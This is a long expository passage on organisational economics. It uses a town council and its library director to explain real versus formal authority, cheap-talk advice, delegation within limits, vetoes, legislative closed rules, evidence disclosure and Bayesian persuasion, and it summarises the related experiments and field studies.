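The council searches until a little more effort would cost (1 − αe)B, so it searches less if the director is thorough (high e) or wants much the same things as the council (high α).

The table assumes that the director's search costs her be²/2, which makes her best effort e = 1 − E.

| Council informed (E) | Director informed (e) | Director's real authority | Someone finds a good site |
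|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

When the council's chance of knowing the sites rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the director's real authority falls from 0.49 to 0.16, because the council makes the decision more often and she searches less hard. The chance that anyone finds a good site falls slightly, from 0.79 to 0.76.

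This loss of initiative is the model's best-known reason for approvers not to check everything, but in the example it is small. The council gets its own favourite twice as often at 0.6 as at 0.3. Ignoring the resources spent on the search, the council would be better off at 0.3 only if it valued the director's favourite at more than 91% of its own. An approver should therefore worry about discouraging the proposer mainly when the two want nearly the same thing or when checking takes a lot of resources.

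If the council gives the director the final decision, she works harder because nobody can overrule her. She searches until the marginal disutility of effort reaches (1 − βE)b. With β at 0.5 and E still at 0.3, her effort rises from 0.7 to 0.85. The council, however, has less reason to learn anything.

The director can also influence how much the council knows. Suppose she has an engineer's map that would make the council's search much easier. Aghion and Tirole show that she gains from sharing it only if β is greater than e, because an informed council gives her βb on average and an uninformed one gives her eb. In the table's first row, a director with β at 0.5 keeps the map. In the third row, where she has little chance of finding a site herself, she shares it. So a proposer who has worked hardest on a plan may be the least willing to help others check it.

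An uninformed approver still has some power if the proposer can prove what she knows. If some sites would harm the town, the council can refuse to approve any site until the director produces evidence, such as a flood survey, that it isn't one of them. This prevents the worst outcomes and takes little of the councillors' time, though it doesn't get the council its favourite site.

### What adds to the proposer's real authority

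An approver with more matters to examine knows less about each. Aghion and Tirole argue that a firm may want its managers to be somewhat overloaded, because subordinates work harder when they are sure their managers have no time to interfere. A manager's promise not to interfere would be less convincing, since she could break it. A proposer can also cause the overload. A director who sends forty contracts to one meeting, for example, gains real authority over most of them.

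Urgency has a similar effect. In a version of the model where the approver starts investigating only after the proposal arrives, each day of checking delays the benefits. The less time the project has left to be useful, the sooner the approver stops checking and accepts the recommendation. A proposer whose plan doesn't suit the approver may therefore want to submit it late, although an approver who understands this will be suspicious of late proposals. Approvers can protect themselves by starting to investigate early. Aghion and Tirole note that outside members of a thesis committee who wait for the finished thesis usually have little choice but to pass it.

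Having several approvers can weaken scrutiny because each leaves the work to the others. Suppose a single councillor who received all the benefit of a good choice would search hard enough to learn the truth half the time. If five councillors share the benefit equally, find searching equally difficult and work separately, the chance that at least one of them learns the truth is only about a third. This assumes that the difficulty of an extra unit of search rises in proportion to the amount already done. Extra approvers help if a little searching takes no effort and anything more is impossible. In that case, five councillors who each have a 20% chance of noticing a problem will catch it 67% of the time. A council can get more from its members by making each responsible for particular subjects.

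Approvers who want different things may have more reason to check for themselves, because they can't rely on each other's advice. But if they decide together, the proposer may be able to play them off against each other, as in the division of the repair money.

The proposer also gains real authority when the approver can reward her for results, because she has more reason to find a good project and the approver has less reason to check her choice. Her real authority therefore does not prove that the approver is worse off. According to an account that Aghion and Tirole cite, General Electric's head office in the 1980s ran its established businesses through budgets and bonuses but took a close interest in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where good performance was harder to measure.

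### A promise not to interfere

Some approvers know enough to overrule a proposal and choose not to. A council may approve a director's minor proposals even when it disagrees, so that she will keep bringing ideas, and step in only when a mistake would be serious. Its voting record would look the same if it knew too little to judge the proposals, but an informed council can stop deferring whenever it likes.

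In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy argued that a boss can always take back a decision she has informally delegated, because the law and the company's rules still treat it as hers. Her promise to accept her subordinates' choices is believable only if she would lose more later by breaking it than she would gain now.

Suppose the council has promised to accept the director's choice of suppliers, and then learns that overruling her once would save $50,000. If it overrules her, she stops looking for bargains, which costs the town $20,000 a year from next year on. If the council values each year's money at 80% of the previous year's, the future loss is worth $80,000 today, so the council keeps its promise. If an election is near and it values each year's money at only 60% of the previous year's, the loss is worth $30,000, so it breaks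 its promise.

A council that doesn't know what it could save by breaking its promise has no particular saving to tempt it, so ignorance can make the promise more reliable. But ignorance also leads the council to approve choices it should have stopped. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy point out that a firm can make the promise binding by selling the division to its managers, who then own the right to decide.

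### Bosses who keep control at a cost

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game, played mostly by students in Zurich. In each pair, the principal began with the right to choose one of 36 cards, and the agent could only recommend one. One card lay face up and was worth 10 points to both players. Among the rest, one was worth 40 points to the principal, another was worth 40 points to the agent, and the other 33 were worth nothing. Each player got 20 or 35 points from the other's favourite, depending on the version of the game. The principal could hand the choice to the agent before paying for a chance to see what all the cards were worth.

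People used the right to choose almost exactly as the model predicts. Among principals who had kept that right, those who learned what the cards were worth always picked their own favourite, while those who learned nothing followed the agent's recommendation 94% of the time.

Principals were much more reluctant to give up the right to decide than the model predicts. In the version where delegation paid best, a principal got 35 points from the agent's preferred option and could expect to earn 25.6 points by delegating and 23.3 by keeping control. Principals delegated in only 42.7% of cases, although those who did earned 45% more on average than those who didn't. In a version with a smaller predicted gain, they delegated in 35.5% of cases. Practice only partly overcame this reluctance. When Fehr and colleagues ran 50 rounds instead of ten and made delegation more profitable, principals still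 delegated only 56.5% of the time in the second half.

In the version that most favoured delegation, 92% of the decisions to keep control came from principals who, by their own estimates of the agent's effort, would have earned more by delegating, so misjudging the agent doesn't explain most of these decisions. They seem to have disliked the idea of an agent overruling them. Among principals who had delegated, those who found their favourite card and saw the agent pick another were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who found nothing, although both groups had earned the same from the agent's choice. Principals also delegated more in a version where they couldn't learn anything after delegating, and so couldn't have a recommendation rejected, even though delegation paid less there.

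Players with the right to choose also searched more than the model predicts, and the other players searched less. When both players got 20 points from the other's favourite and the principal kept control, the model predicted a 55% chance that the principal would be informed and a 25% chance for the agent. The actual efforts were closer to 65% and 15%, which lowers the agent's real authority from the predicted 11% or so to about 5%. Depending on the version, 30% to 50% of the players without control made no effort, though a little would have cost them almost nothing.

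These results suggest that the loss of initiative may be greater than the model implies, because subordinates give up more easily than they would if they cared only about income. But players changed partners every round, so they had no chance to build the trust that Baker, Gibbons and Murphy describe. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, also found that managers often kept the decision, in a game where the worker already had all the relevant information.

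### Buying paper and toner in Punjab

In the model, the approver is the party whose interests are at stake, but in many organisations the approver is another employee with interests of her own. *The allocation of authority in organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) tests what happens when such an approver loses some of her power.

A field experiment run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, involved 600 officials who buy supplies for public offices. Before the government paid for a purchase, an auditor had to approve the paperwork. The auditors were supposed to prevent waste and corruption, but they could also hold up payments by asking for more documents. The experiment gave some purchasing officers more cash to spend without advance approval and a fixed list of the documents an auditor could demand. It offered others bonuses for getting good value, gave a third group both,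 and left the rest unchanged.

The researchers compared prices for standard goods such as paper and printer toner, adjusting for quality. Greater autonomy alone lowered prices by 9% without lowering quality. The effect was larger where auditors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses alone did little, except where auditors approved purchases promptly. An officer with a slow auditor can't do much to earn a bonus, because suppliers who expect late payment will charge more however hard she bargains.

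Chance determined which officers got more autonomy, so the study is strong evidence that an approval step can cost more than it saves. But the goods were simple, and investigators could compare their prices afterwards, which would be much harder for a bridge or a software system. The officers also still faced audits after the purchase. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the study, adds that greater autonomy might attract dishonest officers in the long run, though it might also change who applies to be an auditor, perhaps for the better. A town that wants to copy the reform should therefore drop only the advance approval and keep thorough audits of past purchases.

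### Why officials have the upper hand

Aghion and Tirole took their approach from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought knowledge gave officials much of their power. In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, he compared a politician in charge of trained officials to an amateur facing experts. The officials have both technical training and the facts they collect in their work. A minister can match their training by hiring an outside engineer, but the engineer won't have read their files. Weber thought officials protected this advantage by keeping as much secret as they could. In 1918 he called for the German parliament to have the right to hold inquiries, so that its members could question officials and see documents themselves.

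William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) models a budget-maximising government bureau that knows more than the sponsor approving its budget, usually a legislature. The bureau offers a certain amount of service for a certain budget, and the sponsor takes the offer or gets nothing. The bureau knows both what the service costs and what the sponsor would pay, but the sponsor doesn't know the cost. Apart from this difference in knowledge, the model is close to the setter model with a reversion point of zero.

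Suppose the council would pay $20,000 a year for the library to open for its first hour each week, and the value of each extra hour falls steadily to nothing at 100 hours. If each hour costs $10,000, the council would do best to buy 50 hours for $500,000. But the average value of 100 hours is also $10,000, so the director can offer 100 hours, twice the ideal number, for $1 million and leave the council no worse off than with no library. If an hour costs only $6,000, the director can make the same offer and have $400,000 left over for comfortable offices and extra staff. The council would see this surplus only if it knew her costs.

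### How a sponsor can regain control

Gary Miller and Terry Moe objected in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983) that Niskanen had portrayed the sponsor as too passive. A legislature creates the bureau, can decide what kind of offer it will accept, and can conceal how much it would pay.

The council in the example could refuse to consider a single package and instead ask the director for a price per hour, then decide how many hours to buy. If she quotes the true cost of $6,000, it buys 70 hours for $420,000. If she quotes $10,000, it buys 50 hours for $500,000, and if she quotes $14,000, it buys 30 hours, again for $420,000. A director who knows what the council would pay quotes $10,000. The new rule halves her budget, but she still charges more than the true cost.

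The council can make overcharging riskier by hiding what it would pay. Suppose the director thinks the council is equally likely to be less enthusiastic than this, valuing the first hour at only $12,000, with the value again falling steadily to nothing at 100 hours. A quote of $10,000 would then bring in only about $167,000. Her best quote given this uncertainty is $7,500, much closer to the true cost. Concealment works less well for elected councillors than for private buyers, because councillors who campaign on longer library hours reveal what they want to the director.

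The evidence on budgets doesn't support Niskanen's original model very well. Officials often ask for more money, and legislators often refuse. In *The Power of the Purse* (1966), Richard Fenno found that the House Appropriations Committee reduced about three-quarters of the requests it received from 36 federal bureaus between 1947 and 1962. But a bureau that expects a cut will inflate its request, so these cuts don't show whether the final budgets were too large.

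Officials may also have less reason to want large budgets than Niskanen supposed. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap reported in 1989 that US federal employees in fast-growing agencies earned little more than those in other agencies. Patrick Dunleavy argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials would rather do interesting policy work in a small office than manage a large one. He pointed to the British civil service, where from 1988 senior officials went along with moving much of the routine work, and most of the staff, into separate agencies. Niskanen later accepted that a bureau is more likely to seek a large discretionary budget, the money left after it has paid for what it promised, than a large total budget. Such a bureau is wasteful but does not necessarily provide too much of the service.

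An approver can't tell from a budget's size or growth whether the proposer has taken advantage of its ignorance. It can learn more by comparing the cost of each unit of service with the cost elsewhere. If similar towns open their libraries for $6,000 an hour and a library director asks for $10,000, the council can ask her to explain the difference.

### Giving the approver its own experts

If knowledge gives proposers power, approvers should get more of what they want when they gain expertise and less when they lose it. American state legislatures provide a rough test. In the early 1990s, 21 states limited how long legislators could serve, which later forced out many of the most experienced members. Governors and their agencies could keep their own experts.

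John Carey and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and compared states with and without term limits. The limits had hardly any effect on what kinds of people won seats. But legislators in states with term limits reported that governors and state agencies had more influence over legislation, and party leaders and committee chairs had less. These are impressions, but from people well placed to notice a change. Bruce Cain and Thad Kousser found more direct evidence in California, where after term limits the legislature made smaller changes to the governor's budget and asked agencies for fewer reports. The 1990 ballot measure that introduced California's limits also cut the legislature's spending on itself by more than a third, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to lost experience and how much to lost staff.

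The effect of expertise is also hard to separate from the effect of time. Kousser and Justin Phillips compared governors' budget proposals with the budgets that legislatures passed between 1989 and 2004. Governors did better against part-time legislatures than against professional ones. Professional legislatures have more staff, but Kousser and Phillips attributed the difference mostly to their longer sessions. Members who have to return to other jobs can't keep arguing over the budget for long. Similarly, hiring analysts won't help a council much if its members don't have time to negotiate.

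Other studies suggest that expertise matters most when the two sides disagree. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan studied state laws on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Legislatures wrote more detailed instructions for agencies when they were in conflict with the governor, but mainly if their members were well paid, which Huber and Shipan used as a measure of their ability to write such laws. Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower found a similar pattern for US presidents from 1905 to 2013. Before Congress strengthened its staff and committees in the 1940s, presidents issued more executive orders when their opponents controlled Congress. Afterwards they issued fewer in that situation. Much else about the presidency changed in the same decade, so the timing alone can't prove that staff made the difference, but the pattern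 fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which an approver gains more from knowledge when the proposer wants something different.

An expert office can also give the approver figures that the proposer doesn't control. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, partly to stop depending on the president's budget staff for estimates. Twenty years later, President Clinton's administration predicted that its health plan would soon reduce the federal deficit, but the office estimated that the plan would increase it for the first several years. The plan never came to a vote in either chamber. It had many other problems, so the estimate may not have been why it failed, but it gave Congress an alternative to the administration's figures.

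A town council can't afford an office like that, but it could pay an accountant for a few days each year to examine one part of the library's budget, chosen at random. The accountant should report to the councillors and get the library's raw records as well as the director's summary. Otherwise the council gains the accountant's training but still lacks the facts, and Weber thought officials' knowledge of the facts gave them a greater advantage than their training did.

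### Measuring who decides

Aghion and Tirole suggest several ways to find out who has real authority in an organisation. An observer can ask people who work there, check whom the decisions benefit, count how often the superior overrules her subordinates, or see whom outsiders try to influence. If a company selling catalogue software takes the director to lunch and never calls a councillor, its sales staff have probably learned that the director chooses the software.

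Counts of rejected proposals leave out those that the proposer held back, as the surveillance court pointed out. They are more useful when broken down by topic. A council that rejects 5% of the director's proposals overall may reject 20% of those on opening hours, which every councillor understands, and none of those on computer contracts. The lack of rejections on computer contracts is a reason to ask whether anyone on the council understands them.

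The time approvers spend on each decision helps show whether they know as much as the proposer. If a council deals with forty contracts in two hours, it has three minutes for each, which is too little to learn anything that wasn't in the director's summary. A long discussion is weaker evidence that councillors know a proposal well, since they can spend an hour on minor details such as the colour of the chairs. Better evidence comes from comparing the time spent with the time an independent check would take, and from seeing whether councillors spend longer on the proposals that matter most.

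The most direct way to test what approvers know is to ask them before they see the proposal. Each councillor could write down what she expects a new computer system to cost, which options exist and which she would choose. If councillors leave the answers blank, or answer only after reading the director's summary and repeat its wording, the council is relying on the director.

A council can also investigate a random sample of proposals from scratch to estimate how often it knows enough to use its vote. Suppose it normally overrules 2% of proposals, but after thoroughly investigating 20, it would have chosen differently on 6. If it knew as much about every proposal, it would overrule about 30% of them, fifteen times as many as it does now. This suggests that it normally knows enough to use its vote in about one case in fifteen. With only 20 proposals, the estimate is rough, and anything from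 one in 25 to one in seven is plausible. The director shouldn't know in advance which proposals the council will investigate, or she will take special care with those. If she knows only that some will be investigated, she may take more care with all of them, which would reduce the disagreement the council is trying to measure.

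## When to take advice and when to hand over the decision

A council that rarely knows enough to overrule its library director can ask for her advice and keep the last word, or it can let her decide. If she wants something different from the council and it can't check what she says, her advice may contain so little information that the council would do better to hand over the decision.

### Why advice becomes vague

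Suppose the town plans a new branch library. The right size depends on how many people will use it, which the director knows and the council doesn't. As far as the council can tell, any size from 0 to 10,000 square feet is equally likely to be right. The director always wants 1,000 square feet more than the council would want if it knew what she knows. This gap is her bias. The council knows about it, and she can't prove what she says.

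She can't credibly report the exact size. If the council believed her, she would add 1,000 to the true figure. If the council subtracted 1,000 from whatever she said, she would add 2,000, and so on.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that vaguer advice can still be credible. In its model, the expert divides the possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. Here the director can say whether the right size is below or above 3,000 square feet, and the council then builds the middle of that interval, 1,500 or 6,500. If the right size is exactly 3,000, she wants 4,000, which is 2,500 away from both. She prefers 1,500 if the right size is below 3,000 and 6,500 if it is above, so she has no reason to lie.

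A boundary at 5,000 wouldn't work. The council would build 2,500 or 7,500, and a director who knew the right size was 4,500 would want 5,500, so she would claim the right size was above 5,000. For her to be honest, each interval must be 4,000 square feet wider than the one below it, which is four times her bias. Two intervals of 3,000 and 7,000 fill the 10,000 range, but three would need more than 12,000. With a bias of only 100 square feet she could credibly distinguish seven intervals, and with a bias of 2,500 or more she could convey nothing.

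Even when useful advice is possible, the council may ignore the director, which gives her no reason to choose her words carefully. Crawford and Sobel found that, before the expert learns the facts, both sides prefer the pattern with the most intervals.

### What each arrangement costs the council

We can compare the arrangements by the council's loss, measured as the squared distance between the size built and the right size. With the whole range scaled to 1, a bias of 1,000 square feet is b = 0.1. A council that decides without advice builds 5,000 square feet, and its expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083. With advice, the expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. If the director decides, she always builds 1,000 square feet too much, so the loss is b², or 0.01.

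| | Expected loss, b = 0.1 | Expected loss, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Council decides blind | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Council decides after taking advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Director decides | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Director decides, up to a limit of 1 − b | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

With the smaller bias, the council's loss is a third as large when it hands over the decision as when it takes advice. With a bias of 3,000 square feet, advice conveys no information, and the council does slightly better by guessing than by letting the director decide.

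Vague advice hurts the director too. With b = 0.1, her expected loss is 0.041 when the council acts on her advice, but it would be only 0.01 if the council knew the truth and built exactly what it wanted. She would therefore be better off if she could make a promise to be honest that the council believed.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared advice and delegation more generally. He found that the decision-maker should delegate unless the bias is too large relative to her own uncertainty. In the branch example, advice that sorts the sizes into N intervals leaves an expected loss of

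1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

With two intervals this is 1/48 + b², and with more intervals it still exceeds b². Delegation is therefore better whenever advice conveys any information. It is also better than deciding without any information when b is below about 0.29. Foerster and Habermacher describe this as a choice between losing information and losing control.

A given bias matters more when the approver already knows roughly what is right. If the council had narrowed the right size to a range 3,000 square feet wide, building to the middle of that range would typically miss by about 870. That is better than letting the director overbuild by 1,000 every time.

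Dessein's comparison assumes that the council can commit to accepting the director's choice. When she picks 5,000 square feet, the council can infer that the right size is 4,000 and will be tempted to build that instead. Knowing exactly what it would gain by overruling her makes its promise harder to keep. If she expects to be overruled, she is merely giving advice again, and her advice becomes vague.

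The comparison also assumes that the expert already has the information. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who chooses what to learn. He finds out what suits him if he will make the decision himself. But if he can only advise, he knows that the decision-maker will discount advice based on such information, and in some cases this leads him to learn things that are equally useful to both. In those cases, advice works better than delegation. So a council that wants the director to study residents' needs as well as her staff's may have a reason to keep the decision.

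Dessein also found that a decision-maker can do better by delegating to an intermediary. Suppose b = 0.3 and the council lets the town manager decide after hearing from the director. The manager wants 1,500 square feet more than the council and 1,500 less than the director. Because her interests are closer to the director's than the council's are, the director can tell her something useful. The council's expected loss is then about 0.066, lower than if it decided blind or delegated fully to the director.

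### Setting limits instead of reviewing each case

The council can do better still by letting the director build any size up to a limit. With a bias of 1,000 square feet, the best limit is 9,000. She builds to the limit only when the right size is above 8,000, and in those cases the right size averages 9,000. A higher limit would let her build too much on average when she reached it, and a lower one would make her build too little. The same reasoning gives a limit of 7,000 for a bias of 3,000. In this example, a well-chosen limit is better than a blind decision until the bias reaches half the range.

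In work published in 1984, Bengt Holmström showed that, in this example, no arrangement without payments does better than letting the expert choose within a single range. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano extended the analysis in 1991 to a bias that changes with the facts. A single range remains best if the bias changes moderately, but if it changes a great deal, the approver does best to offer just two options. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), Alonso and Matouschek covered a wider class of cases and found that a single range is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

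*Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) explains why banning sizes in the middle of the range does harm. If the director cannot build between 4,000 and 6,000 square feet, she builds 4,000 when she wants 4,800 and 6,000 when she wants 5,200. The average size stays the same, but the errors vary more, which makes both sides worse off. Advice has the same drawback in an extreme form, because it leaves her to choose between 1,500 and 6,500.

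A council has to guess the director's bias to set a limit, but the guess can be somewhat wrong and the limit will still help. If the council sets a limit of 7,000 and her bias is 1,000, its expected loss is 0.015, half the loss from taking advice. If it sets a limit of 9,000 and her bias is 3,000, the loss is 0.063, which is still less than from a blind decision.

Limits also take less of the approver's time than reviews. A councillor can see that a branch is under 9,000 square feet without knowing how many people will use it. She still has to resist cutting an 8,000-square-foot plan that she suspects is too big. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) models an approver who deals with a series of experts and keeps her promises not to overrule them only because she will need to make such promises again. When the expert's bias is small, her best policy is usually still to let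 the expert decide up to a threshold.

### Keeping a veto

Many approvers would rather let the director propose a size but keep the right to refuse it. Dessein found that a veto usually leaves the approver worse off than full delegation, unless the bias is extreme. Suppose the town builds a standard branch of 5,000 square feet if the council refuses. The director knows that 5,500 is right but wants 6,500. If she proposes 6,500, the council works out that 5,500 is right and refuses, because 5,000 is closer. She therefore has to exaggerate, and the council can no longer distinguish between cases where the right size is near 5,000.

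How much a veto hurts depends on where the reversion point lies. Mylovanov restates Dessein's result that, when all sizes are equally likely, full delegation is better than a veto if the bias is no more than a third of the distance from the reversion point to the top of the range. That limit is about 3,300 square feet if a refusal means no branch at all, and about 1,700 if it means a branch of 5,000. With a larger bias, the veto is better, provided the council isn't too averse to risk.

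Dessein took the reversion point as given. Mylovanov let the approver choose it and found that a veto can then do as well as the best limit. Suppose a refusal means a branch of 9,000 square feet and the director's bias is 1,000. When she proposes 5,000, the council infers that 4,000 is right and accepts, since 9,000 would be much worse. If she proposes more than 9,000, it refuses. The outcome is the same as with a limit of 9,000. In the setter model, a council that knows its ideal budget is safest if a refusal leads to that budget, but a council that depends on the director's knowledge needs a reversion point it would rarely choose, so that it isn't tempted to refuse reasonable proposals.

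The result depends on both sides expecting this pattern, and the same rules also allow less useful patterns. It may also fail if the director wants too much when the right size is small and too little when it is large, as a director who likes medium-sized branches would.

A limit is usually simpler for a single number like floor space. A veto is more useful when nobody can list all the acceptable decisions in advance. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let Congress block agencies' decisions without passing a new law. Mylovanov quotes Justice White, who warned in his dissent that Congress would now have to write impossibly detailed laws or give its power away.

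A veto also helps when the proposer is tempted by projects that nobody should carry out. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, showed that a veto can then beat delegation whatever the size of the bias, provided that the threat of refusal makes the proposer drop low-quality projects and that such projects are common enough to matter. Unlike Dessein's proposer, who builds a worthwhile branch that is somewhat too big, Marino's might build one in a neighbourhood that doesn't need it.

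In *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, Hu and Lei consider an expert whose preferences don't depend on the facts, such as a director who always wants the biggest branch. They find that a veto arrangement is best if the approver is more averse than the expert to the risks of departing from the status quo.

### Why a legislature might give up amendments

The US House of Representatives can write its own rules, yet since the late nineteenth century it has often barred its members from amending committee bills. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, argued that a majority may benefit from this restriction even though it loses some control. If the House can rewrite a bill, it treats the bill as advice, and the committee has a reason to be vague. The committee also has less reason to study the subject, since its findings will have little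 influence. A closed rule, which bars amendments, lets the committee use what it knows without fear that the House will use the same information to rewrite the bill against the committee's wishes.

In the branch example, the director has more reason to study how many people will use the branch if she will make the decision herself. With her bias of 1,000 square feet, a study reduces her expected loss by 0.083 if she decides, but by only 0.053 if she just advises the council. If the study takes effort worth 0.06 to her, she will therefore do it only if she decides. Without the study, the council has to choose without knowing how many people will use the branch, and its expected loss is 0.083, compared with 0.01 if she does the study and decides. A closed rule gives a committee less freedom, because the House can still keep the status quo, but it also gives the committee more reason to study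 the question.

Gilligan and Krehbiel concluded that the House gains from a closed rule as long as the committee's preferences aren't extremely different from its own and expertise isn't too hard to acquire. The House can also encourage expertise by appointing committee members whose views are closer to its own or by making research easier. Their argument is weaker if the committee's knowledge, such as the condition of one building, applies only to its own plan, because the House can't easily use it to write a different one.

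*Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) corrected part of the theory. When a committee's members have different biases, an open rule can let the House learn everything it needs by comparing what they tell it, while a closed rule always wastes some information. When the members all lean the same way, no rule works perfectly, but the closed rule uses information better. The paper goes further than Gilligan and Krehbiel by finding that this gain outweighs what the House concedes to the committee, however far apart their preferences are. The case for barring amendments is therefore strongest when the experts all lean the same way, which is also when House members may be most suspicious of them.

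The House's own votes offer some support for the informational theory. *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation* (2012) found that bills whose sponsors had more extreme preferences were less likely to get a closed rule. This is the opposite of what one would expect if closed rules served only to protect extreme sponsors from the rest of the House. But majority leaders also use closed rules to block amendments that would divide their party, so the theory explains only part of how the House uses them.

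### Whether people advise as the model predicts

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) reports laboratory experiments designed to test Crawford and Sobel's model. Senders' messages revealed more about the truth than the model predicts, and receivers relied on them more than it predicts, but average earnings were very close to its prediction. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, saw similar behaviour among participants in Taiwan.

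This honesty may not come from conscience. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, found that most of the people who told the truth in strategic settings were doing what served them best, given how they expected others to behave. If so, they may stop telling the truth when their expectations change. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, ran an experiment in which two senders with private biases advised the same receiver. The senders revealed more than the theory predicted at first, but they exaggerated more over time and communication broke down. A director who has advised the same council for ten years may behave more like the senders in the later rounds, although a reputation for honesty also matters more to her than to a student in a laboratory.

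*The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) tested Gilligan and Krehbiel's later theory, in which two informed committee members advise a legislature. The members improved the legislature's decisions even when they were biased, but passed on less information when their biases were more extreme.

These experiments support the model's central claim that advice gets worse as interests diverge, but they give less reason to trust its exact numbers. To match delegation in the branch example with b = 0.1, advice would have to reduce the council's typical error from about 1,760 square feet to 1,000. An unusually honest director might manage that, but the earnings in Cai and Wang's experiments suggest that a little extra honesty won't usually be enough.

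### Choosing an arrangement

An approver can start by comparing the proposer's bias with the error she would probably make on her own. In the model, delegation within limits is at least as good as advice at every level of bias. In practice, advice is often better when the approver can't keep a promise to accept the proposer's decision, or when she has useful knowledge of her own.

| Proposer's bias | Value of the proposer's information | Suitable arrangement |
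|---|---|---|
| Small | High | Delegation, with a limit on extreme choices if one is easy to set |
| Small | Low | Advice, since little is lost if it is vague |
| Moderate | High | Delegation within limits, or a veto if the limits are too hard to write down |
| Moderate | Low | The approver decides, and uses advice only for broad distinctions |
| Large | High | Delegation within tight limits, or a veto if the main danger is harmful projects |
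| Large | Low | The approver decides without relying on advice she can't check |

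## How the proposer chooses the evidence

Besides advice the council can't check, the library director often has evidence to offer, such as a visitor count or a consultant's report. She can't forge this evidence, but she may be able to leave it out or choose in advance what it will measure.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Suppose the library has tried opening on Sundays, and a counter at the door recorded the average number of visitors. The director wants to open every Sunday, so she wants the council to believe the average was high. The council considers every figure from 0 to 100 equally likely. The director can show the council the record or say nothing about it.

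If the council took silence to mean an average figure of 50, a director would show any record above 50 and withhold the rest. But silence would then mean a figure between 0 and 50, so the council should assume 25. A director with a record of 40 would now rather show it. Once every director with more than 25 does the same, the council should assume about 12, and this continues until only a director with no visitors has nothing to gain from showing her record. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling. If it works, the council learns the director's record without having to demand it.

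It stops working if the council can't be sure that a record exists, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the counter was broken, and the director has no way to prove that it was. If she reports nothing, she may have no record to show, and a council that reasons correctly estimates the figure at about 24. That estimate averages the cases where the counter was broken, in which the figure could have been anything, and the cases where she hid a record, in which the figure was low. The director therefore hides any record below 24. If the counter breaks half the time, she hides any record below 41.

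Disclosure can also be expensive, a case Robert Verrecchia analysed in 1983. Suppose the director has to pay for an audit before she can show her record, and the expense is as bad for her as the council lowering its estimate by 10 visitors. She then stays silent if her record is below 20. The council takes silence to mean 10 visitors, so a director with 20 raises the estimate by 10 when she shows her record, which is just enough to make up for the audit.

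In both cases the council draws the right conclusion from silence, but real approvers may not. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. A receiver who thought silence was uninformative would guess 3, but if unravelling were complete she should guess 1.

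Senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. This suggests they stayed silent because it worked. A sender with a 2 gains from silence whenever the receiver guesses above 2. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. A council that never learns the missing figures may repeat the same mistake for years.

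Until 1994, American makers of salad dressing could usually choose whether to print nutrition information on the bottle. In a 2000 study of supermarket sales data, Alan Mathios found that all the low-fat dressings had carried a label and most of the fattier ones had not. If unravelling had been complete, all but the fattiest dressings would have carried one, and shoppers would have learned nothing new from compulsory labels. But when the law made labels compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of the market. The law also standardised the labels, so part of the change may have come from making them easier to compare.

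### A prosecutor and a judge

A proposer can also influence the evidence by choosing which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a prosecutor can gain this way, even from a judge who reasons perfectly.

The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report everything he finds.

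Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to 30 convictions. But suppose the culprit always leaves blood of a group that three in seven people share, and the prosecutor orders a blood-group test instead of a DNA test. All 30 guilty defendants match, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant who matches is therefore exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the judge convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

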